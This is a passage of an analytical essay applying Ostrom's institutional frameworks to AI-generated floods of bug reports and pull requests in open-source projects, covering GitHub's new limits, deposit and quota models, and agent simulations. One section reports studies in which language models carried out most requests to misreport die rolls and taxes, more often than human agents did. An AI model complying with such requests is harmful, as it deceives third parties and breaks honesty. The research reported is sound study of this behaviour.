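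The payoff rule rewarded a valid report and charged nothing for an invalid one. Let $p$ be the chance that a report is valid, $R$ the reward and $c$ the reporter's cost of preparing it. Someone interested only in the money submits a report when $pR > c$. As with pull requests, AI may bring $c$ close to zero, and a very small $p$ is then enough. If every report takes the same time $r$ to check, the maintainers spend $r/p$ for each confirmed vulnerability. This time rises from $6r$ at the old rate to between $20r$ and $30r$ at the new one.

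The other rule types help explain why the maintainers had so little protection. Anyone could become a reporter, which is the default boundary condition, and no scope rule limited the total number of reports. No aggregation rule required anyone outside the project to agree that a flaw was real before the maintainers looked into it. The position of reporter also came to include people who passed on a tool's output and could not answer questions about it.

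The information row shows why bug reports are harder to filter than code. Automated tests can reject some bad code before a person reads it, but a report of a nonexistent bug looks real until somebody tries to reproduce the bug. Robles and German use this difference to explain why NumPy, SymPy, Matplotlib and several other projects permit disclosed AI code but forbid AI-written bug reports.

Ending the payments changed the payoff rule, but the total number of reports kept rising. Removing $R$ takes away one motive for sending a report, but others remain, such as professional credit or wanting the bug fixed, and $c$ is still low.

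Ostrom lists entry fees in the boundary row of the checklist, and curl could have tried one too. If each reporter paid a deposit $f$ and lost it when the report was invalid, someone with no preparation cost would submit only when $pR > (1-p)f$. A deposit of one tenth of the reward would deter a reporter with a one-in-twenty chance of being right, but not one with a one-in-six chance. This assumes that reporters know their own odds, which people who trust an AI tool too much may not. A deposit could also deter skilled researchers who have no money to spare, as the fee does to players in Ostrom's tennis example.

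### Where the checklist falls short

The seven types overlap in practice. The deposit is a boundary rule if its aim is to control who may report, and a payoff rule if its aim is to make people pay for false reports. Kilo Code, an AI coding tool, limits each contributor to three open pull requests. One researcher could read this as "a contributor must not open a fourth" and classify it as a choice rule, because the aim is an act. Another could read it as "no contributor may have more than three open" and classify it as a scope rule, because the aim is an outcome. Ostrom describes the choice and scope categories as places for whatever does not fit the other five. She grants that a rule of one type affects other parts of the situation. For instance, New York's limit on taxi medallions is a boundary rule, but it also raises drivers' potential earnings and may make passengers wait longer.

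Overlap becomes a bigger problem when analysts sort topics instead of individual rules. In the clinical study by Morgan and colleagues, legal liability appears under five of the seven headings (position, boundary, aggregation, scope and choice rules). Liability may well be relevant to all five, but listing it under so many tells readers little about what to change. The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020), a manual for coding institutional texts, gives the more precise method of classifying one statement at a time, and allows several statements of the same type to govern a single situation.

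Two coders may classify even a single statement differently. Robles and German asked an AI system, Claude Opus 4.7, to classify each project's policy as permitting, regulating or prohibiting AI contributions. They compared its answers with their own for twelve projects and found discrepancies, particularly in this classification, so they checked every case by hand. Even so, they quote the policy of Jellyfin, a media server, when discussing projects that prohibit AI and again when discussing those that regulate it, and later list Jellyfin among projects that permit disclosed AI code. This is only indirect evidence about Ostrom's rule types, which the comparison did not involve, but her seven overlapping categories are unlikely to be easier to apply consistently than these three.

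The most serious weakness for a maintainer is that the checklist doesn't show which change matters most. Figures from Afroz and colleagues suggest that most of the extra volume comes from the choice row, where existing contributors can now do more, rather than the boundary row, where effort no longer works as a filter. In 2025, the 294 projects received about 520 more pull requests a week than expected from their earlier trends, an increase of 6.8 per cent. Only about 25 of these came from people who made a single contribution to a project, and nearly all the rest came from people who contributed more than once.

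The boundary row looks more important for quality. The acceptance rate for recurring contributors fell 3.45 per cent below the projection, and the shortfall for one-time contributors was about five times as large. The figures are only a rough test, because a newcomer who sends two pull requests counts as a recurring contributor, and the data end in December 2025, before the sharp rise in labelled slop. Still, they show how an analyst can use evidence from outside the checklist to rank the rows. McGinnis similarly recommends beginning with two or three competing explanations of the outcome, and only then looking for the components of the situation that distinguish them.

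In reply to the complaint about ranking, Ostrom argues that rules work as a configuration, so the importance of one rule depends on the others in force. She cites laboratory experiments by Grether, Isaac and Plott on the allocation of airport landing slots. Participants had to agree unanimously, and the experimenters varied what would happen if they didn't: the existing allocation would continue, chance would decide, or those with the most slots would lose some to those with few or none. The results depended strongly on which fallback applied, even though the unanimity rule stayed the same, so an analyst could not have given that rule a stable rank by itself.

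Applied to the software project, this draws attention to what happens when no maintainer reviews a pull request. That fallback hardly mattered when reviewers could keep up, but it determines the outcome of more contributions as the queue grows. Leaving unreviewed requests open adds to the backlog, while closing them automatically after a month discards good work along with bad. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) lists automatic closure among the measures projects have adopted, and notes that such restrictions may also create friction for legitimate contributors.

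Ostrom uses her Snatch Game to show how many rules may have to change at once. In the game, one household can offer goods for exchange and the other can take them without giving anything back. She predicts that with no rules, nobody will offer anything. Introducing even elementary property rights requires seven new rules, which create the position of judge, determine who may trade and who may judge, allow people to trade and to report theft, oblige the judge to act, and require both parties to agree to an exchange. If the judge is permitted but not required to return stolen goods, the arrangement may fail even with the other six rules in place, for example because the judge is the thief's brother.

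The reply is convincing about single rules, but if any rule can fail because of another, an analyst can always blame a disappointing result on the rest of the configuration. This makes it hard to refute the claim that a particular rule works. There are also many possible combinations, 128 with only two versions of each rule type. Ostrom concludes that nobody can work out the best combination in advance, and that people who change their rules are running experiments based on a partial analysis.

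For someone designing such an experiment, the checklist is most useful after choosing a rule, to find what else the rule will affect. For example, PocketBase's restriction belongs in the boundary row and reduces the load immediately. But it also affects what Ostrom calls succession rules, the boundary rules that determine how people move from one position to another. While the restriction lasts, outsiders cannot become trusted collaborators by sending good pull requests.

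## AI as shared infrastructure in the robustness framework

A software project can keep strangers from opening pull requests only if its hosting site can block them or its maintainers have time to close each request by hand. Many projects use a site run by an outside company, so the rules they can enforce depend partly on that company. None of the seven rule types covers the company, but *A Framework to Analyze the Robustness of Social-ecological Systems* (Anderies, Janssen and Ostrom, 2004) treats such suppliers as a separate component.

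The robustness framework has four components. In an irrigation system, the resource is the water, and the resource users are the farmers who draw on it. Public infrastructure includes the canals, the rules-in-use, and whatever makes those rules easier to monitor and enforce. Public infrastructure providers maintain the canals and make the rules. In a small village the farmers may do this themselves, while elsewhere a government office does it.

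The four components affect each other. Farmers take water, pay or elect the providers, and help maintain the canals. Providers invest in the infrastructure, which changes how water flows and how farmers can reach it. Outside disturbances, such as floods or new job opportunities, can affect any component. Anderies and colleagues argue that the link between users and providers strongly influences whether a system lasts, and that earlier research often ignored it.

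### Robust to what?

Anderies and colleagues borrow their definition of robustness from engineering, where a system is robust if it maintains some desired characteristic despite fluctuations in its parts or its environment. Anyone who calls a system robust therefore has to specify the characteristic and the fluctuations.

Robustness to one disturbance can create fragility to another. For example, a small group of farmers may clear their canal on a fixed day each year, when everyone can see who is missing. This works well while conditions stay familiar. If a new road lets some of them take better-paid work elsewhere, too few may remain to clear the canal, and the group has no other way to do the work.

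The same problem arises in large engineered systems. *Design for Dynamic Fitness* (Garcia, Deslatte and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 urban water utilities in the United States using data from 1990 to 2024. Reservoirs smooth out daily and seasonal variation, so managers and politicians don't have to respond to all of it. But central works that serve a whole city are slow and expensive to change, which becomes a problem when the climate moves outside the range they were built for. The institutions that coped with more complex conditions invested in both processing information and having several possible responses, which took resources.

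### Institutions as one kind of infrastructure

*Institutions and the performance of coupled infrastructure systems* (Anderies, Janssen and Schlager, 2016) extends the idea of infrastructure to nearly everything in the system. It distinguishes five types: hard (canals, roads), soft (rules and procedures), natural (wetlands), human (knowledge) and social (relationships). All five need investment, and they produce most of their value in combination, as computer hardware does with software. The paper presents this as a new unit of analysis for the existing frameworks rather than another framework.

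The lobster example shows why the change is useful. Lobster fishers mark their traps with painted buoys, so everyone can see who is fishing where and can easily cut loose a trap in the wrong place. Because the equipment makes monitoring and punishment easy, an observer who studied only the formal rules might credit them for success that is due more to the buoys.

The effort of writing a patch, which GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* calls "friction", similarly benefited open-source software by accident, because it filtered contributions. If we extend the 2016 paper's terms to this case, the filter was a spillover from the old tools, so nobody was responsible for replacing it when the tools changed.

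### A quantitative version: hedgerows in the Auvergne

*Integrating adaptation pathways and Ostrom's framework for sustainable governance of social-ecological systems* (Pichancourt, Brias and Bonis, 2025) turns the coupled infrastructure version into equations for hedgerows in central France. Hedgerows provide wood, fruit, shade and food for pollinators, but they cost money to maintain and can create hazards. The model covers a rural network and one on the edge of a town, under three levels of drought stress. It replaces users, infrastructure and providers with three roles (exploiting the hedgerows, conserving them and making policy), which the same person can combine.

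Without its terms for regulation, management and spillovers, the equation for the hedgerows' capacity to provide services, $R$, is roughly

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = R\,(g - k + sC - hE)$$

where $g$ is natural growth, $k$ is damage from drought, $sC$ is support from those who conserve the hedgerows, and $hE$ is harvesting by those who exploit them. Similar equations describe how each role gains or loses capacity to act.

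A state is satisfactory if every benefit is at or above a minimum that people need and every cost or hazard is at or below a maximum. Let $K$ be the set of satisfactory states. A starting state is viable over a period $T$ if at least one sequence of governance decisions $u$ keeps the system in $K$ throughout:

$$\text{Viab}_K(T) = \{R(0) \in K : \exists u \text{ such that } R(t) \in K \text{ for all } t \in [0,T]\}$$

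Pichancourt and colleagues compared nine governance arrangements, which differ in their roles and how those roles interact. People could change arrangement every five years over 30 years, which gives seven decision points and $9^7 = 4{,}782{,}969$ possible sequences. In the model, no arrangement was viable if kept for the whole period, least of all the one most common in the area today. The rural network had fewer viable sequences than the other network. Without extra drought, its owners first had to contract with the state for payments, and 20 years later had to create a new role to arbitrate between exploitation and conservation.

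Some sequences also helped one group at another's expense. The best sequence for pollinators increased fruit production and reduced hazards, but left less wood and shade and a less attractive landscape. The range of safest sequences was wider under moderate drought than under mild or severe drought, and Pichancourt and colleagues can't fully explain why.

These are predictions, not observations of hedgerows that people governed in these ways. For lack of data, the model also leaves out the cost of switching between arrangements, so some sequences it counts as viable may be too expensive in practice.

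The definition of viability could be useful for software projects even without the equations. Suppose a project requires that contributors wait no more than two weeks for a review, that at least five newcomers a quarter have changes accepted, and that a person reads every accepted change. Closing the project to outsiders might satisfy the first and third conditions but would violate the second. Handing all reviews to an AI model might satisfy the first two but would violate the third. This example applies the method with invented thresholds, but it shows why a shorter review queue alone is poor evidence that a project is doing well.

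### Where the links can fail in an epistemic commons

In the software project, the resource is reviewer attention, and its users are the contributors. The infrastructure includes the hosting site, the contribution policy and any AI models that people share. Its providers are the maintainers, the hosting company and the companies that supply the models. *Design Principles for Robustness of Institutions in Social-Ecological Systems* (Anderies, Janssen and Ostrom, 2003), which presents an earlier version of the framework, suggests that the distinction between resource and infrastructure may be unnecessary for a fully engineered system such as a computer network. The distinction is still useful here because nobody can add reviewers' hours the way a company adds servers.

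The middle column below draws on the problems listed in the 2003 version. The right-hand column applies them to the software project, and its entries are possible failures rather than findings.

| Link | Failure in an irrigation system | Possible failure in the software project |
|---|---|---|
| Resource and users | Too little water arrives when crops need it | Pull requests exceed what reviewers can read |
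| Users and providers | Users avoid paying, or providers keep the money | The hosting company doesn't learn what maintainers need, or has no reason to act on it |
| Providers and infrastructure | Providers neglect maintenance | The company improves tools for writing code and neglects tools for filtering it |
| Infrastructure and resource | The works have no useful effect | An AI reviewer produces comments that maintainers must check, and saves no time |
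| Infrastructure and the way users draw on the resource | The works have unintended effects | A limit on open pull requests leads people to send larger ones |
| Users and infrastructure | Users have no incentive to help with upkeep | Contributors stop improving tests and documentation |
| Outside forces on the resource and infrastructure | A flood destroys the canal | An outage takes down the site or a shared model |
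| Outside forces on users and providers | New jobs draw farmers away | Employers start rewarding the number of contributions |

The relationship between users and providers is more likely to fail when the providers don't depend on the resource. At the extreme, Anderies and colleagues warn, providers can behave like what the economist Mancur Olson called "roving bandits", who take what they can with little concern for the future. A "stationary bandit" invests in the infrastructure because it expects to collect revenue for years, though it has no regard for the users' welfare. GitHub's incentives are closer to a stationary bandit's, because it would lose business if maintainers left, but its staff don't review pull requests to other people's projects. Companies that train models on public code and text depend on epistemic commons as a whole, but the decline of any one project would hardly affect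 them.

Users may also stop maintaining infrastructure after somebody tries to help them. Farmers in Taiwan used to pay fees to 17 irrigation associations, which maintained the local canals. In 1993 the government agreed to pay the fees for them. According to Anderies and colleagues, farmers became much less willing to volunteer for maintenance or monitor the canals, upkeep declined steeply, and the cost of water rose. Taiwan's economy was also moving away from agriculture, so the change in fees may not explain the whole decline.

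A study of 39 irrigation systems in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh supports the idea that outside options matter. As some farmers earned more away from their land, some systems collapsed because maintaining them was no longer worthwhile, while others with greater economic value changed their rules and survived. AI could give software users a comparable outside option. Someone whose agent can repair a private copy of a program has less reason to report the bug, improve the documentation or help another user. The irrigation cases show that this mechanism can operate, but whether it does in software needs to be tested separately.

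Relying on a few model providers creates a different weakness, because people who use the same model may make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain kind of fault one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If all three accept the same AI model's verdict, and the model also misses the fault one time in ten, the extra reviewers add no protection. Shared tools produced the duplicate reports on the Linux security list in a similar way.

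Sharing a model also lets every project benefit at once when the provider corrects a fault, which would not happen if each project had its own model. Relying on one model may therefore make projects more robust to faults the provider knows about, but more fragile to faults it doesn't know about, price rises, or the model's withdrawal. Water utilities reduce this kind of risk by drawing on several sources and storing water. Similarly, a project could review code with a different model from the one that wrote it, though models trained on similar data may share blind spots. Having some maintainers regularly review code without AI is more like storing water, but it takes time that the project is trying to save.

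### GitHub changes what projects can enforce

In February 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced two settings for all public and private repositories. One turns off pull requests and hides existing ones. The other lets only collaborators, meaning people with write access, open pull requests, although others can still read and comment on them. Before this, a project could announce that it accepted changes only from collaborators, but its maintainers had to close everyone else's requests themselves or use GitHub's temporary limits on activity. The new settings made such a rule much easier to enforce.

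Both settings are optional, and repositories are still open by default. GitHub decided which settings to build, and each repository's administrators decide whether to use them. Contributors have no formal say in either decision. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) reports that one developer called the February change "anti-OSS" (hostile to open-source software) because it would keep out newcomers. Others replied that maintainers had always been free to refuse contributions, and one pointed to requests for such a setting going back years.

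GitHub has since added finer controls. In June it let maintainers limit how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once, and exempt people they trust. Drafts don't count towards the limit, but GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's limit, so running more agents under the same account doesn't get round it. By the end of June, administrators could also allow only collaborators to open issues, and in August GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) announced that an organisation could apply one limit to all its repositories. Main Branch, a newsletter for developers, reports that administrators can now archive a pull request, which closes it and hides it from everyone else.

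Projects still choose from the options GitHub provides. Some developers wanted to accept pull requests only from people a maintainer had assigned to an issue, and GitHub replied that it could explore using assignment as a signal. The June limit also doesn't stop a person from sending one pull request to each of several hundred projects. Only GitHub, as the host, can easily see that pattern, and it said in June that it was exploring ways to deal with it.

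There is little evidence so far that these controls work. Maintainers of AutoGPT and Homebrew praise the June limit, but GitHub chose their comments for a post promoting it and gives no figures for review times before and after. GitHub reports that merged pull requests across the site rose from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million. That figure includes work inside companies and excludes pull requests that maintainers rejected, so it is a poor measure of the load on volunteers.

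GitHub acknowledges that restrictions on pull requests can affect well-meaning first-time contributors the most. In the robustness framework's terms, accepting pull requests only from collaborators protects a project against a flood of requests from strangers but makes it more fragile to the loss of a maintainer, since many future maintainers start out as strangers. Limiting the number of open pull requests, with exemptions, offers less protection but still lets newcomers contribute.

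### Does AI belong in the infrastructure box?

In the 2004 framework, public infrastructure is the works and rules through which people jointly use and manage a resource, so a privately owned model does not automatically qualify. A coding agent that one contributor rents is more like a farmer's own pump, while an AI reviewer that serves the whole project is more like a canal. GitHub, which hosts the project, also fits despite its private owner, because everyone in the project uses it to reach the reviewers. But farmers who run their own irrigation association can replace its leaders, whereas a project can only complain to GitHub or move to another host. This difference is one reason unequal power needs separate treatment.

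The 2016 version of the framework makes it easier, perhaps too easy, to classify AI as infrastructure. Anderies, Janssen and Schlager find it hard to separate private capital from shared infrastructure, and emphasise whether something is a foundation for many other activities. AI models are, but so are legal systems, ecosystems and genomes. Calling AI "infrastructure" in this sense therefore establishes very little until the analyst specifies who provides it, who depends on it and what happens when it fails.

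The same model can also appear in several parts of the framework. It is a user when it sends a pull request autonomously, infrastructure when maintainers use it for review, and an outside disturbance when a new release suddenly makes patches easier to write. The framework can accommodate this because it already allows the same person to be a user and a provider. An analyst has to code each use separately, as with an agent's acts, and also record that the uses share a supplier. Otherwise the analyst would miss, for instance, that an outage could stop a project's AI reviewer and many of its contributors' agents at the same time.

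Deciding what the infrastructure is supposed to preserve is harder. Suppose people abandon a public question-and-answer site because AI models answer their questions privately. Anderies and colleagues count a system as collapsed only if both its social and its ecological parts collapse, so by analogy this system survives, because its users have found a substitute. But they are uneasy about such cases, and suggest that a society that survives by moving on to another resource may have adapted poorly to the one it lost. AI may preserve or even improve the system's function if that function is to get each person an answer. But if the function is to maintain a public record that strangers can check and correct, the system has failed, even though every user is satisfied.

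## Models, simulations and experiments that change one rule at a time

A table of failing links can suggest that a project should charge a deposit on pull requests, but not whom the deposit would deter. Answering that takes a model. The following game adds a preparation cost to the deposit calculation for curl, and its numbers are invented for illustration. A contributor gains $b$ if the project accepts a change, pays $c$ to prepare it, and loses a deposit $d$ if the project rejects it. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, someone who cares only about the expected payoff submits when

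$$pb - (1-p)d > c$$

Suppose a careless contributor has $p = 0.1$ and $b = 5$, and there is no deposit. The expected gain is 0.5. Writing the change by hand costs 4, so the contributor doesn't submit. An AI agent cuts that cost to 0.25, so the contributor now submits, with an expected profit of 0.25. Each submission still costs the reviewers 1, so it is a net loss overall unless an accepted change is worth at least 7.5 to everyone else.

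A deposit of 0.5 lowers the careless contributor's expected gain to 0.05, which is less than the cost of 0.25, so they don't submit. A careful contributor with $p = 0.6$ and $c = 1$ still expects to gain 2.8, and submits. Any deposit between about 0.28 and 5 would deter the careless contributor but not the careful one. The deposit of 0.5 stops deterring the careless contributor if a better agent brings their cost below 0.05 or raises their $p$ to 0.4. With the higher $p$, the project receives better changes, but each one still costs the reviewers 1. A deposit discourages submissions that are likely to fail, so it would have done little about the accurate reports that later overloaded curl.

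Like the deposit suggested for curl, this one may not deter people who overestimate their chances. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a survey of authors at a computer science conference. Their median estimate of their chance of acceptance was 70 per cent, but the actual rate was about 25 per cent. If the careless contributor in the game believed that $p$ was 0.3, they would expect a gain of 1.15 after the deposit and would submit.

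### Quotas and fees

Lawford's own model compares fees with quotas in academic publishing. On 1 October 2026 the preprint repository arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month, after monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years. In the model, an author has $M$ manuscripts, may submit only $K$ of them, and picks the best. If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of the submitted manuscripts is

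$$1 - \frac{K+1}{2(M+1)}$$

With a quota of two, an author whose AI tools raise $M$ from four to ten still submits two manuscripts, but the manuscripts' expected average value rises from 0.70 to 0.86. The author only has to rank the manuscripts correctly, so being equally overconfident about all of them does no harm.

Lawford compares this quota with a fee that produces the same number of submissions. The fee works better if it affects all authors equally, because someone with five strong papers can send all five. But a fee that is trivial to one author may be prohibitive to another, and then reviewers spend time on the first author's weaker papers instead of the second's better ones. In a simple version with ten manuscripts and a quota of two, the quota works better once the standard deviation of authors' sensitivity to the fee exceeds about 15 per cent of the mean. As the number of manuscripts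 grows, the fee has to rise to keep submissions steady, and it can eventually exclude the more sensitive authors altogether.

Lawford's quota helps only if authors have more work than it lets them submit. That fits the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, whose editors complained of people sending four to six papers within a week or two. It doesn't fit the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues counted, where the median author had opened one. A software contributor who hasn't read the agent's code may also be unable to tell which of several changes is best.

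A rule can also move work elsewhere. In *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026), authors take rejected manuscripts to the next journal down the ranking, so a fee reduces the total demand for referees only if authors give up, try fewer journals or switch to journals that ask for fewer reports. By extension, someone deterred by one software project's deposit could send their agent to a project without one. The game above would then overstate how much the deposit reduces volunteers' work across all projects.

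### Computing the effect of a rule before adopting it

The submission game has one decision and one rule. Once several people act in turn, working out the consequences by hand takes a long time. Montes, Osman and Sierra (2022), in *A computational model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, automate this with the Action Situation Language (ASL), a formal language for describing an action situation to a computer. The user writes separate files about the people, their physical setting and the rules. Each rule has a priority number and takes the form "if this condition holds, then this follows". Default rules have priority zero, and a rule with a higher number overrides them where they conflict, so a group can add a proposed rule without rewriting the rest.

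A program then builds a game from the files. It applies the boundary, position and choice rules in that order, followed by "control" rules, which determine the result of each combination of actions. It repeats the choice and control steps until the game ends. After the user adds payoffs, the program works backwards from the final moves to find an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. The group can compare the predicted outcomes with and without the new rule.

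Montes and colleagues take one of their examples from a 1994 book by Ostrom, Gardner and Walker. Two fishers, Alice and Bob, each choose between a good spot worth 10 and a poorer one worth 5. If they meet, each can stay or move to the other spot, and moving lowers the payoff by 2. If they meet again, they fight. The stronger fisher is more likely to win, and the loser loses 6. Montes and colleagues compare these default rules with two alternatives. Under "first in time", the faster fisher keeps the spot. Under "first to announce", a randomly chosen fisher names a spot and has a right to it by going straight there. The figures in the last column of the table are calculated from the paper's payoffs and probabilities, and the paper does not report them.

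| Rules | Predicted behaviour | Chance of a fight | Expected joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Each usually heads for the good spot, and often neither gives way | About 51% | About 9 |
| First in time | Both race to the good spot, and the loser moves to the other | None | 13 |
| First to announce | The announcer takes the good spot, and the other fisher goes straight to the poorer one | None | 15 |

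Software projects use a similar rule when contributors claim an issue before working on it. Based on the model, claims should prevent duplicate work, but that result depends on a fisher being in only one place at a time. A contributor with several agents could claim and work both spots. The announcement rule would then give everything to whoever announced first, much as some contributors take most of a project's simplest tasks.

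The first-in-time rule also prevents fights because the slower fisher cannot stay. That is a fair model of a GitHub setting that blocks strangers' pull requests, but not of a written ban, which people can ignore. A model of a ban has to include the option of breaking it, a chance of detection, and someone who decides whether to punish.

Montes and colleagues do this in another example, based on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on norms. One player can gain 3 by cheating, and a monitor notices 60 per cent of the time. Punishment reduces the cheat's payoff by 9, but it also reduces the monitor's by 2 and brings the monitor no benefit. The monitor therefore never punishes, and the player cheats. Adding a second monitor who can punish the first for neglecting this duty changes nothing, because the second would also lose 2 by punishing. Real maintainers may enforce a rule because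 they care about the project, but the monitors in this model have no such motive unless the analyst includes it in the payoffs.

ASL has no information rules, and its players lack information only when they move at the same time. It therefore can't directly represent a requirement to disclose AI use. The time needed to build the game also grows exponentially with the number of players, so the method works much better for two fishers than for a thousand contributors.

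### AI coding and the supply of open-source software

A model of a whole market can cover many more people by leaving out their individual moves. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) uses one to study what happens when people use open-source packages through an AI agent instead of reading the documentation and contacting the maintainers.

In their model, developers pay to build a project before they know how good it will be. They release it if the reward from its users will cover the cost of packaging and maintaining it. AI makes packages easier to use, and because developers build new software partly from existing packages, it makes development cheaper too. But people who use a package through AI bring its maintainer no paying customers, job offers or reputation. If $v$ is the share of use that goes through AI and $\bar{\pi}$ is the original reward per user,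 the reward becomes

$$\pi = \bar{\pi}(1-v)$$

In the short run, only developers use AI, and the reward stays at $\bar{\pi}$. More people start projects, and the average quality of released software rises. In the long run, ordinary users also switch to AI, and the reward falls. If 70 per cent of use goes through AI, the reward per user falls by 70 per cent. At the parameter values Koren and colleagues prefer, cheaper development can offset a fall of only about 11 per cent. Their formulas therefore give a 70 per cent fall in the number of released packages and a fall of about 74 per cent in the number of projects started. Users' welfare falls by about 36 per cent, even though AI has made each package easier to use.

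This result depends on the assumption that the reward is proportional to direct use. In an extension of the model, developers start as many projects as before if about 84 per cent of the reward comes from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company contracts. The predicted fall in welfare also requires that people switch more readily between direct and AI use of the same package than between different packages.

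Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing web pages, fits the assumption well. Its downloads rose, while its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80 per cent. But Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations contribute 7.7 billion dollars a year to open source, mostly as employees' time. A maintainer on a salary has less to lose when visits fall. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the decline depends on how many maintainers resemble Tailwind's. Koren and colleagues take their estimate of how readily users switch between packages from a study of video games, because no direct estimate exists for open-source software.

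The model also assumes that each project has a single developer, and it leaves out reviewing. It therefore predicts that maintainers will have too little contact with users, whereas the overloaded projects are receiving too many contributions. Both can happen at once, because someone who never opens the documentation can still have an agent send a pull request. Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to use, which would be a payoff rule in Ostrom's terms. This would help sustain the supply of packages in their model, but it would shorten a review queue only if maintainers spent the money on reviewing.

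### What people ask their agents to do

These models assume that people act on their payoffs alone. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which most people did not act this way until they could delegate. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point reported, so they always earned more by reporting a lower roll as a six. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to report the rolls themselves or to delegate in one of three ways.

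Of the people who reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. About 75 per cent were honest among those who specified which number the machine should report for each roll, and about 50 per cent among those who trained it by choosing one of three sets of examples. Among those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent were honest. A second study of 801 people made delegation optional and found very similar figures among those who delegated. Köbis and colleagues think that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without spelling it out.

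The comparison is somewhat uneven because people using the dial counted as honest only if they chose the most accurate of its seven settings. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead. Different standards for machines probably don't explain the findings either. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated the same division of money as most appropriate whether the decision-maker was a person or a language model acting for someone.

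Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, and recruited 975 others to act as the human agents. They found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans to, but the machines were more likely to comply. Across this study and a similar one on tax, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while language models carried out roughly 60 to 95 per cent. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instruction, reduced compliance the most.

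The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. These are all old, so current systems may comply more or less often. The dial result doesn't have this weakness, because the machine in that study was a simple program.

The tax study is closer to a commons because cheating left others with less money. Participants owed 35 per cent of their earnings to the Red Cross and could declare less than they had earned. On average, they intended machine agents to declare 82.9 per cent of their earnings, compared with 85.0 per cent for human agents. The difference is statistically reliable but small.

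Applied to pull requests, these findings suggest adding a term $h$ to the submission game for a contributor's reluctance to send work they suspect is poor:

$$pb - (1-p)d > c + h$$

Without a deposit, the careless contributor expected a profit of only 0.25, so a slight reluctance would have stopped them. Telling an agent to "get something accepted" may reduce $h$ as well as $c$. If so, requiring contributors to list exactly what they checked could deter some of them even if nobody verifies the list. A project could test this by requiring the list from a random half of its contributors.

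Other experiments suggest that delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation increased prosocial behavior in a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* describes an experiment that in effect changed an information rule by varying whether participants knew they were dealing with a person. Payoffs were no lower when the other side could secretly delegate to a language model (0.71 on the study's index) than when participants knew they faced a human (0.69). The effect of delegation probably depends on what the task rewards and how people give their instructions.

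### Language-model agents sharing a fishery

Unlike any of these delegation experiments, GovSim includes a resource that runs down with use. In this simulation, language-model agents share a resource such as a fishery or a pasture. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models tested in GovSim sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term effects of what they took.

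In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) adds lawmaking to the fishery. Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units a round to survive. The fish left after each harvest double in number, up to a ceiling. Agents can propose laws as short computer programs, preview their effects, and vote on them. Laws that pass apply automatically in later rounds. Rehm ran each condition 40 times, using eight language models.

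When fish were plentiful, 75 per cent of runs with lawmaking lasted all 12 rounds without starvation, compared with 52.5 per cent of runs without it. The difference is not statistically significant after correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.211), although Rehm presents it as a benefit. When the lake could not feed all five agents, the share was 2.5 per cent with lawmaking and zero without it.

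Two variations on this last condition each changed one feature. The first let a single agent enact laws without a majority, a change in the aggregation rule. Survival rose from 2.5 to 15 per cent, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.062). The second started the group with a shared reserve of 100 units, and survival rose to 27.5 per cent. The successes with a reserve were also better, because all five agents remained in ten of the eleven successful runs. Rehm's measure counts a run as successful even if the group expels members to save food.

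Rehm also held a law fixed and varied how it affected the voters and how it was presented to them. A law that removed an agent won 8 per cent of votes when the removal was immediate and the preview named the victim, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. The gap remained when voters were shown the full program.

It is hard to know how far such results apply to people. In another of Rehm's tests, one sentence of framing raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. In a simulation like this, the text of a rule is also part of the prompt, so a new rule may change behaviour through its wording as well as its incentives. Results also vary with the type of model. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites a study in which reasoning models avoided paying to punish others and contributed less. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm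 Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta (2025) usefully checks that a simulation reproduces known findings about people before using it to study how norms develop among agents.

Rehm's agents can write laws and expel voters, but they can't replace majority voting or the program that checks their proposals. Laboratory experiments on people have similar limits. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) lists several in which participants voted on whether to adopt punishments or chose to join a group that had them. The participants could change a rule, but the experimenter had decided which rules were on offer and who could vote. In a real software project, contributors who dislike a deposit can also copy the code and start a rival project with its own maintainers, which the submission game does not allow.

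## What written AI rules say

Software projects, unlike participants in an experiment, write their own rules, and many publish AI policies, which show what rules real groups have chosen. A single policy may mix orders, requests, threats and definitions, so researchers comparing hundreds of policies need a consistent way to break down each sentence.

### The institutional grammar

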